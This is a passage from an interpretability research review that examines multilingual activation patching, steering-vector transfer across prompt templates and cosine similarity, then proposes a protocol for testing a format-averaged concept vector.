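The control doesn't show that the multilingual average is better than every individual language pair. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the model may map a word to the right concept in some languages and not in others. If so, a German-only average would repeat any mistake the model makes with the German word, and the multilingual average could do better just because it includes a language that the model handles well. Comparing the multilingual average with each of the five pairs separately would settle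 this.

The average may also leak the answer. The model had to answer in Chinese, and Chinese was one of the five input languages, so one fifth of the average came from a hidden state at the Chinese word for "book". That hidden state might help the model write the word even without a shared concept.

The result is evidence against the extreme version of the second hypothesis, in which the model's representations of a concept share nothing across languages. It doesn't show that concept and language are fully independent, since an average can work well if the shared part is large and concept and language interact only moderately. Dumas and colleagues leave open whether the two are entangled in subtler ways.

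### Writing definitions from an average

All those prompts ask for translations, so the averaged state could represent "book" as a word to translate. Dumas and colleagues therefore also patched averaged states into prompts that ask for a definition. The target prompt lists words with their definitions and ends with a new word, whose hidden state they replaced at every layer. They averaged over either translation prompts or definition prompts in other languages.

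A separate model scored each definition by how similar its meaning was to definitions in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. Definitions from averaged states were about as good as those the tested model wrote when given the word normally, and sometimes better. They were slightly better than definitions written from a single foreign-language state. Averages from translation prompts did about as well as averages from definition prompts, so states taken from one task also work in another.

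I find this more informative about format averaging than the translation result, because the target prompt has a different layout and asks for a different kind of answer. But the automatic score is crude, because a definition of "magazine" might score fairly well for "book".

Dumas and colleagues took their concepts from a list of 200 everyday words for things a picture can show. They did not test abstract concepts such as justice, or concepts closely tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods). Most of the models date from 2023 or early 2024.

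### A later test with stricter language controls

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging test with 398 nouns and human translations, using EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 26 points during its training. They removed English and both target languages from the source prompts, which mostly removes the leak in the earlier study. Cantonese stayed among the sources when the output was Mandarin, so some overlap probably remains in that case, but this isn't a concern for English or Russian output.

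Körner and colleagues also used a stricter score that required the complete expected word. Dumas and colleagues had added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all acceptable words, which can give credit for "organizer" when the answer is "organ".

For most language pairs, patching in the average was at least as accurate as giving the model the word to translate in the ordinary way. The gains were largest for English answers and smallest for Russian ones. A single state from the same language pair as the target gave no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. In another control, a single state from a prompt that only repeats an English word did better than the average for English answers early in training.

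Native speakers then examined the answers and found that some gains did not come from better translation. The French word "avocat" means both lawyer and avocado. EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" with the ordinary prompt and as "attorney" with the averaged state. Few languages use one word for both, so the average favours the sense most of them share. The model also copied the French "tour" into English from the ordinary prompt, but wrote "tower" when given the average, which contains no French word to copy.

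Picking out one sense of an ambiguous word is a good reason to average over languages. But these gains suggest that the improvement depends partly on how many ambiguous words a test contains, so a concept like bread might gain little. For the rarest words, the averaged state even produced more wrong answers than ordinary translation did when the input was French or Spanish.

### Steering with a vector from another template

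In the April 2026 preprint *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf tested whether a steering vector made from one prompt template works on other templates in the same language. The study covers 12 tasks, such as antonyms, plurals and capital cities, with eight templates per task. The antonym templates include "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Each template can supply a vector for the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 across the 12 tasks and six models.

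For each template, Nadaf took the mean last-token hidden state of 15 prompts with correct worked examples, subtracted the mean for 15 prompts with incorrect ones, and added the resulting vector to prompts without examples. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B without chat training. The last column is my calculation of how much of the improvement over no steering remains when the template changes. It assumes that all three accuracies cover the same templates.

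| Task | No steering | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.89 | All |
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.74 | All |
| Capital city | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 94% |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 75% |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 74% |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 35% |

The vectors usually transfer well between templates, though less well than the raw accuracies suggest. For Spanish, accuracy fell by 0.18, which is nearly two thirds of what steering had gained. Transfer between templates of the same style, such as two questions, was no better than transfer between styles. How well a vector steered its own template best predicted its accuracy on other templates, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93.

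Some of these figures are probably too high. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over many layers and steering strengths, and compares it with the model without steering and the model with five worked examples. Neither baseline shows what accuracy a random vector could reach after the same search. For most tasks, the scoring also accepts any output that contains the right answer. This is a weak test when the task is to name a word's first letter, because any output containing that letter might pass.

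### Why cosine and transfer can disagree

Nadaf found that once the task is known, the similarity between two templates' vectors adds little to predictions of how well a vector from one template works in the other. In a regression on accuracy across all pairs of templates, the task alone explained between 40% and 59% of the variance, depending on the model. Adding the cosine between the two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1%.

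The cosine similarity of two vectors doesn't establish whether they have the same effect on later layers. Suppose those layers use only the first of three coordinates. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) then have exactly the same effect, although their cosine is just 0.1. The vectors (1, 10, 0) and (−1, 10, 0) have opposite effects, although their cosine is 0.98.

The regression doesn't show that cosine is always useless. It fits one slope to all 12 tasks, while the correlation within a single task ranged from −0.51 to +0.59 in different models, so opposite trends could cancel. The preprint also reports thousands of cases with a cosine above 0.80 and an accuracy below 0.40. I would disregard that count because, in four of the six models, it exceeds the total number of pairs listed as having a high cosine.

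Nadaf's results seem to conflict with those of Opiełka and colleagues, who found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal across question types and often lost much of their effect in a new format. But the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Nadaf | Opiełka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Formats | Open-ended English only | Open-ended English, another language, multiple choice |
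| How the test prompt indicates the task | By name | By examples of two competing tasks |
| Vector | Difference between complete hidden states | Sum of a few attention heads' outputs |
| Format offset | Mostly cancels in the subtraction | Remains |

The formats are probably the most important difference. In all of Nadaf's templates, the answer is a word that follows directly, so the vectors are never tested in a prompt whose answer is a letter. How the vectors are built matters more for the cosines, because the format offsets that remain in the function vectors can hide a smaller shared part.

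The test prompts also differ in what the vector has to do. A template that begins "The opposite of" already specifies the task, so a vector might help simply by making the model more likely to follow the pattern correctly. In the prompts that Opiełka and colleagues used, the vector has to make the model favour one relation over another. A simple check would be to add Nadaf's antonym vector to the plural templates. If it improved plurals as much as the plural vector does, neither vector would be specific to its task. Building Nadaf's kind of vector from multiple-choice prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the formats.

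### A protocol for a format-averaged vector

For the 20 everyday things in the earlier plan, we need test prompts whose answers depend on the concept, which rules out an empty page-number field. We could use two formats that we didn't use to build the vectors: a Spanish translation, as in the example about dust, and an unfinished dictionary entry.

The earlier plan was to read hidden states at the last token of the prompt. For this test, it makes more sense to read and patch at the last token of the concept's name, as Dumas and colleagues did. The runs already compute those states, but the prompt formats would have to differ in the text before the name.

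A centred vector isn't a complete hidden state, so we can't patch it in as it stands. We first restore what the target format adds to every concept:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \bar{\mathbf{h}}(t) + s_t\,\mathbf{v}(\text{bread})$$

Here **h̄**(*t*) is the mean hidden state in the target format *t*, excluding bread, and *s*ₜ is the typical length of the centred vectors in that format. For a gentler test, we can steer the model by adding α(**v**(bread) − **v**(dust)) to the target's own state.

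The procedure is then as follows.

1. Keep only the test prompts that the model answers correctly without any change, and pair concepts whose answers begin with different tokens.
2. Choose the layer and strength on the calibration concepts, with the same amount of searching for every kind of vector.
3. Patch or steer at that layer and every later one, using each layer's own vectors.
4. Let the model write its complete answer, and sort the answers into those for bread, those for dust, format artefacts and everything else.

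A format artefact is output that belongs to one of the prompt formats used to build the vector, such as an option letter, a French word or the start of an explanation. When a vector fails, counting artefacts separately shows what else it carries. Some artefacts may appear without any intervention, so we also need to count them for unchanged prompts.

We repeat the test with several other vectors, all scaled to the same length as the averaged one.

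| Vector | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Bread, from each building format alone | Whether the average beats a typical format, and whether it beats the best one |
| Bread, from the same total number of prompts in one format | Whether the gain comes from varying the format or from using more prompts |
| Bread, from the target format | Roughly how well a vector can do in this prompt |
| Soap, averaged over the building formats | Whether the model now answers for soap, as it should |
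| Random directions | Whether any change of this size has a similar effect |

The test needs random directions as a control, since those that Sahoo and colleagues tried corrected nearly as many answers as their real direction did. But most random directions have little to do with any concept, so the vector for a different concept, such as soap, is a stricter control. If the soap vector also makes the model answer "bread", the effect isn't specific to the concept of bread.

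The 20 concepts are a sample, so we should compare results concept by concept instead of treating every trial as independent. The results are more convincing if averaging works for 18 of the 20 concepts than if it works in every trial for five and never for the other 15.

We can also check whether the patched states resemble real hidden states. For each one, we measure the distance to the nearest real state at the same layer and kind of position, then compare it with the usual distance between a real state and its nearest neighbour. A large distance makes it more likely that the effect comes from a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, though it doesn't make the result wrong. We can trust a result more if it also holds at lower steering strengths.

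Success in this protocol shows that the model can use the vector when someone supplies it. To test whether the model normally relies on that direction, we take an ordinary prompt about bread, set the hidden state's component along the bread vector to its average over all concepts in that format, and check whether the model still answers correctly. We remove random directions in the same way for comparison. If the model still answers correctly without the bread direction, it may not use that direction, or it may have a backup. Opiełka and colleagues point to earlier work in which models compensated for the loss of a component, so a negative result in this test is weaker evidence than a positive one.
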